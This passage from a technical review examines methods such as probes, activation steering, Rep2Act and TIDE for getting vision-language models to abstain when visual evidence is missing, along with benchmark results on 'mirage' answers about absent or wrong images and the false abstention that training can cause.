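- **Chaotic motion (500 pairs).** The video stops before the outcome of a process that is too sensitive to predict, such as which colour lands face up on a tumbling die. The answerable version shows the outcome.
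- **Ill-posed questions (702 pairs).** The video is intact, but the question has no answer. In the occlusion scenes, it asks for a detail that nobody could observe. In the chaotic scenes, it contains a false premise, such as a ball colour that doesn't exist.

When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best PECS of the 16 models, at 0.292. It answered 63% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. When the prompt allowed models to say "I don't know", the best score was 0.568, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget.

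Models noticed impossible wording about four times as often as missing visual evidence (median across models). Most of the gap comes from the chaotic scenes, where the large Qwen3-VL Instruct model abstained on 82% of questions with false premises but only 12% of cut-off videos. The gap was smaller in the occlusion scenes (45% and 14%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on hidden outcomes (44%) than on unobservable details (41%). A model can detect many false premises from the text alone, so the fourfold gap partly reflects how easy those questions are. Synthetic data full of impossible questions would mostly train models on the kind of abstention they already do best.

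Pramono and colleagues tested probes on Qwen3-VL-8B with 12 combinations of training and test sets. AUROC ranged from 0.57, for a probe trained on false premises and tested on unobservable details, to 0.91, for one trained on walls and tested on false premises. All the figures are somewhat too high because each comes from the layer that did best on the test set.

| What changed between training and test | Average AUROC | Using only cases the model had answered |
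|---|---|---|
| Missing visual evidence or impossible wording | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Type of physical scene | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The last column is the most informative because it leaves out every unanswerable case on which the model abstained, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model is about to say "I don't know". The averages hardly drop, which means the model's hidden states differed between answerable and unanswerable cases even when it gave a confident answer to both. Two other small models, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, gave similar results.

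Sometimes a model's written reasoning includes doubt that its final answer leaves out. Pramono and colleagues reviewed about 100 unsupported answers per model and found this in 24% of those from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL. On false-premise questions, this version abstained less often than the version without reasoning (72% versus 82%). Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with reasoning, so the effect of reasoning on abstention depends on the model.

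### Where the knowledge itself is missing

When perspective distorts the apparent sizes of objects, a model may have no usable information about their real sizes. Zhang and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 270 such views for which object was really larger, and accuracy stayed close to the 53% that comes from always guessing the more common answer. Training the model to express what it represents wouldn't help here, because it seems to represent little about the real sizes.

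These probes tested only for the answer, though, and a model might represent that a view is misleading without representing the answer. Fine-tuning made the same model abstain on most misleading views and raised its accuracy on clear views from 16% to 79%, so the model had learned to tell the two kinds of view apart. It may have used a shortcut, since the camera in a misleading view is always closer to one of the objects.

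The probes that Kim, Song and Lim trained on UNK-VQA performed weakly, which may be another case of missing knowledge, but noisy labels could also explain it. Each model has to be tested on each kind of uncertainty to see whether it registers that evidence is missing.

### Testing whether the signal affects the reply

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, which can show whether those states affect its output. Pramono and colleagues calculated the average difference between the hidden states of unanswerable and answerable cases. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they added a multiple of this difference at layer 20 to push the model towards abstaining on answerable questions, or subtracted it to push it towards answering unanswerable ones. They did the same at later layers in the other two models.

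| Model | Prompt allows "I don't know" | Abstained on answerable questions, before and after | Abstained on unanswerable questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | No | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Yes | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | No | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
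| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Yes | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

The signal can affect the reply. But when the prompt did not permit abstaining, even a large increase in the signal almost never made Qwen3-VL abstain. Strengthening the signal may therefore not be enough for this model, and how it uses the signal when it replies has to change as well.

Both pushes in this experiment make the replies worse, since one causes false abstention and the other causes guessing. The experiment therefore tests whether the direction influences replies but doesn't offer a way to improve them. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might partly represent a general tendency to hedge.

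The effect also depended on where the direction came from. In Qwen3-VL, directions from the occlusion scenes raised abstention on answerable questions to 75% on average, but directions from the chaotic scenes raised it only to 15%. The two visual directions were almost at right angles, so a model may have no single signal for "not enough evidence".

### How Rep2Act connects the signal to the reply

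He and Chen first tried to fix the signal by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B so that its internal score when answering matched its score when judging. Action accuracy, the share of questions on which the model correctly chooses whether to answer or abstain, rose from 76.7% to 77.3%, a gain of two questions on the 300-question test. There was little room for improvement because the score was already almost equally informative in both situations.

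The main method, Rep2Act, directly trains the model to decide whether a question can be answered. The model first writes A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then writes its reasoning and reply, which both depend on that decision. For a question about the dose on a bottle whose label faces the wall, the target output is U, followed by reasoning about the label's position and a reply that explains why the dose can't be read.

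Training combines four losses:

1. **The supervised loss** makes the whole target more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
2. **The routing loss** trains a small classifier, the routing head, to predict A or U from the average of the model's later hidden states.
3. **The margin loss** acts on the scores *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>U</sub> that the model gives the two letters. It is max(0, 1 − *s*(*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>U</sub>)), where *s* is +1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. If the bottle question gets 2.0 for A and 1.4 for U, the loss is 1.6. It reaches zero once U leads by 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing U over A.
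4. **The consistency loss** compares how probable the target reasoning and reply are after the right letter and after the wrong one. It is above zero unless the wrong letter makes them less probable by a set amount. Without this loss, the model could write U and then give a dose anyway.

The routing head first trains alone while the VLM stays fixed. The head and a LoRA adapter then train together on all four losses. At inference, a program takes a weighted average of two probabilities of A, one from the head and one from the letter scores, using a weight chosen on the development set. The program inserts A if the average is at least 50% and U otherwise, and the VLM writes the rest of the response.

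On VAD-R, action accuracy rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model. Removing losses from the 3B version shows how they work together:

| Losses kept besides the supervised and routing losses | Action accuracy | Replies consistent with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| Margin | 78.3% | 89.0% |
| Consistency | 78.0% | 99.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 99.3% |

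With the margin loss alone, 33 of the 300 replies contradicted the model's decision, up from 13. Some of the improvement in the decisions probably didn't carry over to the replies until the consistency loss made the model follow its decisions.

Ordinary fine-tuning achieves much of this gain. Training on detailed targets without a decision letter gave 77.7% accuracy, so Rep2Act's additions add about nine points. That may be a slight overestimate. The experiments with different loss weights repeat the main test result exactly, so He and Chen seem to have run them on the test questions, and they used the weights that scored best in those experiments. With a consistency weight of 0.1 instead of 1, accuracy was 82.3%.

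The routing head contributes little at test time. The 3B model chose the right letter 86.3% of the time using the letter scores alone and 87.3% with the head included. For the 7B model, including the head made no difference, and the head alone was right only 63.3% of the time. A builder could probably leave the head out of the deployed model.

Much of the decision accuracy can also be achieved without training the VLM. A simple classifier using the unchanged 7B model's scores for its first word was right 87.3% of the time, with only three fewer correct decisions than Rep2Act. The advantage of training is that the model can also explain its decision. The untrained 3B model gave poor explanations when a program forced it to abstain.

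Rep2Act also increases false abstention. The untrained 3B model answered every answerable question, while the trained one abstained on 13.3% of them and on 86% of the unanswerable ones. If one question in ten were unanswerable, 1,000 questions would lead to 86 correct abstentions and 120 false ones. Because the decision to abstain is explicit, a developer could move the 50% cutoff to suit the application.

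### Steering without changing the weights

*Dr. No* tries to improve abstention by steering alone. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network with 32,768 features, each with its own direction. The autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of the few features that are active.

1. A program makes 25,000 multiple-choice questions from GQA, all with "Unanswerable" as an option. Of these, 5,000 are answerable. The other 20,000 have a swapped image, an absent object, a false premise or no correct answer among the options.
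2. LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, an open VLM, answers them, and the program keeps the ones it gets right.
3. The program finds the three features most typical of correct abstentions and the three most typical of correct answers.
4. While the model reads a new prompt, the program adds the first three directions to its hidden states and subtracts the other three. A gate makes the push stronger if the abstention features are already active.

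In the table, the score for UNK-VQA is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is low if either accuracy is low. For each of the three parts of MM-UPD, the score is the share of pairs on which the model both solves the original problem and rejects the altered one.

| Method | UNK-VQA | Correct option missing | Unrelated options | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
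| Unchanged model | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Prompt to abstain | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Best confidence cutoff | 37.3 | 41.3 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
| Steering without an autoencoder | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Dr. No | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |
| Dr. No with the prompt | 7.6 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 |

The gains over the unchanged model are consistent but modest. On UNK-VQA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 33% to 50%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 38% to 32%. Steering without an autoencoder did almost as well on that benchmark. *Dr. No* claims to beat the abstention prompt on all three parts of MM-UPD, but its results support this only for unrelated images. The method adds only about 1% to the running time, so it may still be useful to someone who can't fine-tune the model.

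The way the features are chosen may limit the method. Of the unanswerable questions, the program keeps only those on which the model already abstained, so it may find features involved in choosing the option "Unanswerable" rather than in detecting that evidence is missing. The gate also pushes least when those features are inactive, and those cases could include the confident guesses that most need correcting.

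### How much data to generate, and of what kind

Before generating data at scale, a builder can test whether the model already represents uncertainty. A few hundred hand-checked pairs of each kind should be enough for a first probe. Pramono and colleagues computed their steering directions from 50 to 100 pairs per set. The test pairs should come from a different source than the training pairs, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting a wall or traces of editing.

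If the probe works, a small dataset may be enough. Rep2Act learned its decision from VAD-R's 1,226 training questions, of which 613 are unanswerable, less than 1% of the number of unanswerable training questions in Chandu and colleagues' dataset. The 3,406 added examples from ScienceQA and VizWiz trained only the reasoning and replies, because He and Chen excluded their decision letters from the loss. But they didn't vary the amount of data, and the VAD-R questions were left after heavy filtering. The test questions came from the same process, and on two outside benchmarks the 3B model's action accuracy was only 55% to 57%. A few hundred good examples can therefore teach a model to act on one kind of missing evidence, but probably not on every kind.

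The examples should concentrate on cases where the probe detects missing evidence but the model answers anyway. The targets should state the decision to answer or abstain, then the true reason. Each kind of question also needs difficult but answerable examples, such as small but legible print, to limit false abstention. Counting should get a larger share of the examples than other skills, at least for small models, because even after Rep2Act training, the 3B model abstained on only 75% of the unanswerable counting questions, compared with 100% of those about location.

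If the probe fails even on clean pairs, adding more refusal examples is unlikely to solve the problem, because the model may learn whatever cue happens to accompany them. It is better to add answerable questions that train the missing skill, such as comparing real sizes at different distances, and to train the vision component too.

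## Whether training on one kind of missing evidence carries over to another

Nobody can generate examples of every way evidence can be missing, so a training set is more useful if what the model learns from it carries over to cases the set leaves out. Most studies train on one fixed mixture, which makes it hard to tell which examples produced the effect. Ahmed and colleagues instead varied the mixture one component at a time. Their method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), deals with an extreme kind of missing evidence, where the image is blank or isn't the one the question is about.

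### Answers about images that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes, without any sign of doubt, an image the model never received. In a hallucination, a model adds false details to an image it did receive. The paper tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on questions from 20 categories with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

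Gemini 3 Pro often invented diagnoses of heart attack and skin cancer when it was asked to diagnose medical images that were missing, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. A patient whose image failed to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis that no image supports.

Benchmark scores can hide this behaviour. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without the images. They also fine-tuned a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to any X-rays.

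Ahmed and colleagues extend the term "mirage" to replies that treat a wrong image, such as another patient's scan, as the one the question is about. This case is probably more dangerous than a blank image, because a person checking the reply may see a normal scan attached to it.

### Why ordinary training allows mirages

Their explanation starts with what a model loses by ignoring images. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is the entropy H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), and for a model that ignores it, H(*A* | *Q*). The difference is

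H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose 90% of the answers to "Is there a fracture?" are "no" and the X-ray always settles the question. Ignoring the X-ray then adds only 0.33 to the loss. If a question about a document has 1,000 equally likely answers, ignoring the page adds 6.9.

This first proposition is an exact statement about the lowest possible loss. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that training produces a model that ignores images. It also explains much less about documents than about X-rays. Across the ten domains in the study, access to the image raised the accuracy of hosted models by 1 to 77 percentage points, and the gain was largest on scanned documents.

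The second proposition is that training without blank or wrong images does not teach a model how to respond to them, even if the model reads every valid image perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues then assume, without proof, that the model answers as if it had been shown the most likely image for the question. This would explain the alarming diagnoses, since medical collections contain many images of disease.

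To rule out models that ignore the image, they propose a contrast between the right image and several wrong ones. The score for an image *v* is how much more probable it makes the correct answer *a* than a blank image does:

score(*v*) = log *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, blank)

The contrastive loss applies a softmax to all the scores and takes the negative log of the right image's share. With five images, a model that ignores them gives each a share of one fifth, so its loss is 1.61. A model that gives the right image a 90% share has a loss of 0.11. The theorem shows that if images carry any information about the answers, no model that ignores them can minimise the sum of the ordinary loss and the contrastive loss.

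But the contrast doesn't teach the model to abstain. The blank term is the same for all five images, so it cancels out of the softmax, and the response to a blank image remains untrained. When Ahmed and colleagues trained on this loss in a preliminary study, the model improved from 75% to 94% at picking out the right image on a sample of training questions, but its mirage rate only fell from 76% to 72%.

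### What TIDE trains

The method that they recommend has two stages, and the first is not the contrast in the theorem:

1. **Matching images to questions.** The program compares an internal representation of the question with representations of five candidate images, and training pulls the right image closer to the question. This stage never uses the answer. It changes only the projector, the component that converts the output of the vision encoder into a form the language model can use.
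2. **Declining.** Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on valid, blank and wrong images trains a LoRA adapter on the language model. The target is the correct answer for a valid image and a fixed refusal for the others.

The theorem also assumes that training minimises both losses together, whereas TIDE runs the stages one after the other, so the theorem motivates TIDE but does not guarantee its results.

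Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second stage, which trains an adapter. On one set of 500 questions, the adapter alone had a mirage rate of 6.1% and a false abstention rate of 22.2%. With both stages, the rates were 6.0% and 29.2%. A builder could probably skip the first stage, which took about two hours to train on one GPU, compared with about half an hour for the adapter.

### Four versions of each question

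The questions come from ten existing datasets, which include chest X-rays, pathology slides, scanned documents, photographs of signs and video frames. Each question appears in four versions:

- **Valid:** the image that belongs to the question.
- **Blank:** a black image.
- **Same domain:** a different image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray.
- **Other domain:** an image from a different domain, such as a scanned invoice for a question about an X-ray.

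A wrong image can still contain an answer. If someone asks how many tablets to take and the picture shows a different medicine bottle, the model can read a dose from it. A search of the 3,000 same-domain training pairs for matching answers, questions and images found only two that probably had this problem. The search compared words and image files, so it could miss a picture that contains the answer in different words.

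To keep test material out of training, Ahmed and colleagues grouped all questions that shared an image or had identical wording, and put each group entirely in the training, development or test set. They drew each set's wrong images only from that set. This produced 3,000 training questions, 500 development questions and 1,000 test questions, each in four versions. Earlier experiments had used 712 of the test questions or material related to them, so the researchers also reported results for the other 288, which showed the same large reduction in mirages.

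The main judge, GPT-5.5, reads the question, a caption of the image the model received, and the reply. It doesn't count a reply as a mirage if the reply points out the problem or describes what the wrong image shows. The mirage rate is the share of mirages among replies to the three invalid versions.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models, some of them more than once, with different random seeds. The mirage rate fell in all 15 runs, from 45–88% to 3–18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds, the rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, from 23.7% to 3.5% on other-domain images and from 37.5% to 24.4% on same-domain images.

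### What carried over and what did not

The most informative experiment retrained the adapter on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different data mixtures but the same number of training steps. The table gives mirage rates on the 500 development questions and false abstention rates on their valid versions.

| Training examples | Blank | Same domain | Other domain | All three | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
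| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Valid and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Valid and same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Valid and other domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 41.1% | 2.8% |
| Valid and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |
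| Unanswerable questions about valid images | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 73.9% | 1.4% |

Training on valid examples alone more than doubled the mirage rate, which is direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning favours answering. Part of the increase probably comes from the format, since the untrained model writes long replies that often describe the wrong image, while a model trained on short answers gives only an answer. Transfer should be measured against the "valid only" row because every mixture built from the four versions includes valid examples, and a comparison with the untrained model would hide some of the transfer.

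Training on blank images taught the model to handle blank images, but this barely carried over to wrong images, where its mirage rate was still 91.6% for both kinds. This makes sense, because a model can learn to refuse whenever the picture is black without relating the picture to the question.

Training on same-domain images carried over fully to other-domain images, where the mirage rate fell from 95.6% to 5.0%. Training directly on other-domain images gave a similar rate of 7.8%. Transfer in the opposite direction was only partial. Other-domain training reduced the same-domain mirage rate from 93.6% to 47.8%, while direct training reduced it to 25.4%. This is probably because a model can reject an invoice just by recognizing that it isn't an X-ray, but to reject the wrong X-ray it must check the image's contents against the question.

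Some of that difference may come from how cautious each model is overall. The other-domain model falsely abstained on 2.8% of valid images, and the same-domain model on 10.8%. With a different seed, the full two-stage method falsely abstained on 5.6% and had a same-domain mirage rate of 36.0%, so even training on every version leaves many same-domain mirages when the model rarely abstains. There is stronger evidence that same-domain training transfers to other domains. The preliminary study left other-domain images out of training, and the mirage rate on them still fell from 24.4% to 5.4%.

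The wrong images don't seem to need careful selection. In another run, Ahmed and colleagues replaced both kinds of wrong image with random ones, about 85% of them from other domains. The same-domain rate was 16.2%, almost the same as with the designed mixture. The other 15%, roughly 230 images, would have come from the same domain, so a small number of same-domain images may be enough. With two other seeds, the overall mirage rate was less than two points higher with random images.

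### Why unanswerable questions did not help

The row with unanswerable questions about valid images tests whether it is enough for a model to learn how to phrase a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues kept the right image and replaced the question with one that no image could answer, such as when the picture was taken. Three quarters of the training targets were refusals, as in the main method, but the mirage rate was still 77.3%. Two more seeds gave similar results.

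The model seems to have learned which questions to refuse without learning to check the image. When the image was invalid, it still answered 37% to 42% of questions in the three domains of documents and text in pictures, where the questions resemble those used in training. In the other seven domains, it answered 95% to 100%.

This is strong evidence against training on refusal questions with obvious wording, but weaker evidence against training on unanswerable questions in general. All the refusals came from 36 question templates, so the wording alone revealed the label. A well-made contrastive pair doesn't have that shortcut. The paper notes that training on a richer set of questions could transfer better.

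LRV-Instruction, the dataset that made Qwen-VL-Chat worse at abstaining in Chandu and colleagues' comparison, didn't help here either. After training on 12,000 of its examples, half of which had false premises about a valid image, the model had a mirage rate of 73.9%. This is surprising because replacing a photograph of a car with one of a kitchen also gives a question about the car a false premise.

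In both unsuccessful datasets, refusal depends on a change to the question. In TIDE, only the image changes, so the model has to use the image. Chandu and colleagues' inpainted pairs have the same structure, so they may transfer better than their caption-based pairs, but nobody has tested that with this method.

The exact wording of the refusal mattered little here. Using one refusal sentence for all three invalid versions worked as well as using separate sentences for blank and wrong images. He and Chen found a large benefit from naming the missing evidence, but their questions often depend on a small detail in the correct photograph. Recognising that the whole image is wrong probably requires less guidance.

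### New subjects and other benchmarks

To test transfer to new subjects, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the adapter ten times, each time leaving out one domain and every example that used an image from it. The mirage rate on the missing domain averaged 9.0% over three seeds, compared with 45.0% for the untrained model. They also compare it with 8.5% after training on all domains, but that figure is for the full two-stage method. The adapter alone, trained on all domains with one seed, had a rate of 15.2%. The lower rate on domains left out of training is probably due to variation between runs.

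The average also hides two problems. On one set of chest X-ray questions, the mirage rate was still 27%, because chest X-rays look much alike. On pathology slides, the mirage rate was only 9%, but the model also refused 59% of the valid questions. A model that has never trained on a subject can apparently get a low mirage rate by abstaining often, even on valid questions.

MMStar is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that people selected because they require the image. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to 1,028 of its questions and tested a trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them without further training. Compared with the model before training, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, accuracy on the original questions hardly changed (56.3% to 56.7%), and false abstention rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not tied to the training datasets,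 but the invalid images were of the same three kinds as in training.

HallusionBench contains yes/no questions about optical illusions, edited charts and similar images. Accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. Learning to reject irrelevant images therefore didn't make the model better at reading relevant ones. This is not really a failure of transfer between kinds of missing evidence, because most of the benchmark's images are present and relevant.

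In the closest test of a new kind of missing evidence, a small experiment in the appendix, Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images or covered their centres. They treat abstention on these images as neither right nor wrong. But subtracting each model's abstentions and correct answers from the total gives the number of wrong answers.

| Image | Untrained: abstained | Untrained: correct | Untrained: wrong | Trained: abstained | Trained: correct | Trained: wrong |
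|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9.8% | 45.4% | 44.8% | 22.2% | 50.6% | 27.2% |
| Half covered | 19.0% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 63.2% | 21.0% | 15.8% |
| Heavily blurred | 27.4% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 74.8% | 14.8% | 10.4% |

On heavily blurred images, the adapter gave 38.8 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 8.6 points fewer correct ones. Under the scoring rule that penalizes mistakes, it is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.22 times the credit for a right one. So training on blank and wrong images carried over to damaged ones. But the model may be reacting to images that look damaged, whether or not the damage hides the answer. Covering a part of the picture that is irrelevant to the question would help show whether this is the case. None of the experiments includes a clear photograph of the right object from the wrong side, such as a medicine bottle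 with its label facing the wall.

### The cost in false abstention

The amount of false abstention depends heavily on chance. Four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in the seed had very different results on the test questions:

| Seed | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
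| 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

The runs with the fewest mirages abstained most often on valid images. InternVL3-8B's false abstention rate varied even more between seeds, from 6.2% to 44.3%. Someone who trained the model once and reported only the mirage rate could present the run with 44.3% false abstention as very successful.

A developer can adjust how readily the model refuses after training. Both refusal sentences start with the same token, so the program can add a number *b* to that token's score when the model begins its reply. This multiplies the odds of starting a refusal by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. For seed 2, a *b* of −1.79, which cuts those odds to a sixth, lowered false abstention on the development questions from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 54.0%, but it also raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.

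With this adjustment, Ahmed and colleagues compared seeds 0 and 2 at equal rates of false abstention. The two seeds' mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 points without the adjustment, so most of the variation between them comes from how readily the model abstains. The adjustment works only if refusals begin predictably, which is one practical reason to keep the start of the target reply fixed even if the explanation after it varies.

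Training had smaller side effects on larger models. It reduced Qwen2.5-VL-72B's mirage rate from 28.1% to 10.1%, with 4.6% false abstention and no loss of accuracy, though this result comes from a single seed. The same-domain rate remained at 26%, so size did little to help in this hardest case.

### Detecting invalid images without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to block invalid images, as in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026). Ahmed and colleagues did not test that detector, but they compared TIDE with eight others. The strongest of those that need no training uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match. The detector withholds the answer when the score is low.

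| Method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Both TIDE stages | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| TIDE adapter alone | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| SigLIP detector | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Asking first whether the image is suitable | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |

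The detectors match TIDE on mirages but give fewer correct answers. Part of TIDE's advantage probably comes from its 3,000 valid training questions, since fine-tuning on valid questions alone also raised accuracy. A fairer comparison would pair a detector with a model fine-tuned on those questions.

TIDE did better on other base models. Ahmed and colleagues could match TIDE and the SigLIP detector on false abstention in 13 of the 15 runs. Of these 13, TIDE had a clearly lower mirage rate in nine and the detector had a clearly lower one in one. A detector is still a sensible first choice for a developer who can't fine-tune the model, especially if the main risk is a failed upload, because SigLIP separated blank images from valid ones almost perfectly.

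*Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to detect mirages from a model's internal activity. It labels replies by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. This measure is indirect, because a model that used the image may still give the same answer without it. Ahmed and colleagues adapted the released code to predict whether the image was valid. Under a judge that reads only the reply, the mirage rate was 13.1% with the adapted probe and 6.4% with the TIDE adapter. Because they changed the label, this is not a direct test of the original method.

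Mirage rates from different papers are hard to compare because prompts affect them so much. An instruction to answer directly, without explanation, raised the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. With TIDE, the rate rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%. The basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* contains almost the same instruction, although the paper describes it as minimal and without special guidance.

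### How well the judge agrees with people

Two people labelled 420 replies to invalid images without knowing which model wrote them, and a third settled their disagreements. The main judge agreed with the final labels with a kappa of 0.628, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It found 96% of the replies that people considered mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its mirage verdicts. Much of the disagreement was about garbled output, which the judge counted as a mirage and people labelled separately. A judge given only the reply, as in the work of Asadi and colleagues, had a kappa of 0.468.

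The main result holds despite this problem. When the human labels are weighted to represent all the replies, the mirage rate is 39.4% for the untrained model and 11.8% after both stages of TIDE. The corresponding rates from the judge's labels are 44.8% and 13.9%.

The human labels give weaker support to some of the secondary results. By the judge's labels, the first stage alone raised the mirage rate to 69.7%, but by the human labels the rate was 34.8%, slightly below that of the untrained model. Running the stages in reverse order gave 51.4% by the judge's labels and 22.4% by the human labels. The main text says that the human labels preserve the ranking of the five audited models, but the appendix shows that they change the order of three. The claims that matching images to questions makes mirages worse, and that the reverse order undoes most of the benefit, therefore depend partly on how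 the judge treats garbled replies.

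## Testing the trained model on other benchmarks and domains

Most of the gains described so far were measured on test questions made by the same people, with the same methods, as the training data. A builder who wants to know whether a model will abstain sensibly elsewhere has to test it under conditions that differ from training, and the meaning of a good result depends on which conditions differ.

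| Test | What a pass suggests | How a model could pass anyway | Extra control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same pipeline | The model learned the training task | It detects traces of the pipeline | Answerable examples with the same traces |
| A kind of uncertainty left out of training | The behaviour is broader than the trained kinds | The new kind overlaps with a trained one | Compare the two kinds by hand |
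| A new image domain | The behaviour doesn't depend on familiar pictures | It refuses unfamiliar pictures | Answerable questions from the new domain |
| A benchmark built by another method | The behaviour doesn't depend on one builder's edits and definitions | It refuses more of everything | Answerable questions from the same benchmark |
| Naturally occurring cases, such as VizWiz | The behaviour helps with problems that users have | It refuses every poor photograph | Poor photographs that still show the answer |
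| A changed question format | The behaviour doesn't depend on wording or layout | The new format offers "unanswerable" as an option | A version without that option |

Every test should include some controls. The scores of a model that always abstains and one that always answers show how much of a score can come from the mix of questions alone. A copy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary data shows the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. Ahmed and colleagues found that training on valid images alone more than doubled the mirage rate. Tests also need several seeds, because false abstention varies so much between runs, and question-only and image-only probes, which show whether the outside benchmark has shortcuts of its own.

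### Judging better or just refusing more

Suppose a model internally estimates how likely it is that evidence is missing, and abstains when the estimate is above a cutoff. Training can improve the estimate, so that it better separates answerable from unanswerable questions, or it can lower the cutoff. Either change makes the model abstain more often on unanswerable questions, so a test with only unanswerable questions can't show which one occurred.

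Signal detection theory has a measure that can, if the estimates for both kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width:

*d*′ = z(abstention recall) − z(false abstention)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model with 31% recall and 16% false abstention has a *d*′ of 0.5. Lowering its cutoff until it has 84% recall and 69% false abstention leaves *d*′ at 0.5 but raises its score on a refusal-only test by 53 points.

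*VisionTrap* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable visual questions, told models to mark a question as unanswerable only when appropriate. It reports that LLaVA got 96.7% of the unanswerable questions right, the highest rate among the models tested, but also marked almost all of the ordinary questions as unanswerable.

Even an instruction unrelated to missing evidence can make a model refuse unanswerable questions more often. Suresh and colleagues told models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally, placing this instruction before MoHoBench's harmless but unanswerable questions. It raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 13 percentage points. An instruction about missing evidence raised the rate by 27 points, and a vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised it by 41.

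Training a model to express doubt can also affect its answers to questions that have nothing to do with doubt. Cha and colleagues tested their trained LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, where the right answer is "yes" about half the time. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the share of "yes" replies fell from 48.7% to 37.8% and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.1%. These figures imply that the model failed to confirm about 27% of the objects that were present, up from 12% before training.

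### Chandu and colleagues' dataset on outside benchmarks

Chandu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on seven outside benchmarks, six of which are in the table. TDIUC's "absurd" questions are about objects that are missing from the picture. AMBER's yes/no questions cover objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "Ordinary data" again means the instruction data from LLaVA's developers.

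| Model and training data | UNK-VQA | TDIUC absurd | POPE | AMBER | VizWiz | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat, no further training | 41.3 | 95.1 | 81.3 | 87.7 | 66.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, ordinary | 38.0 | 93.2 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 65.6 | 77.3 |
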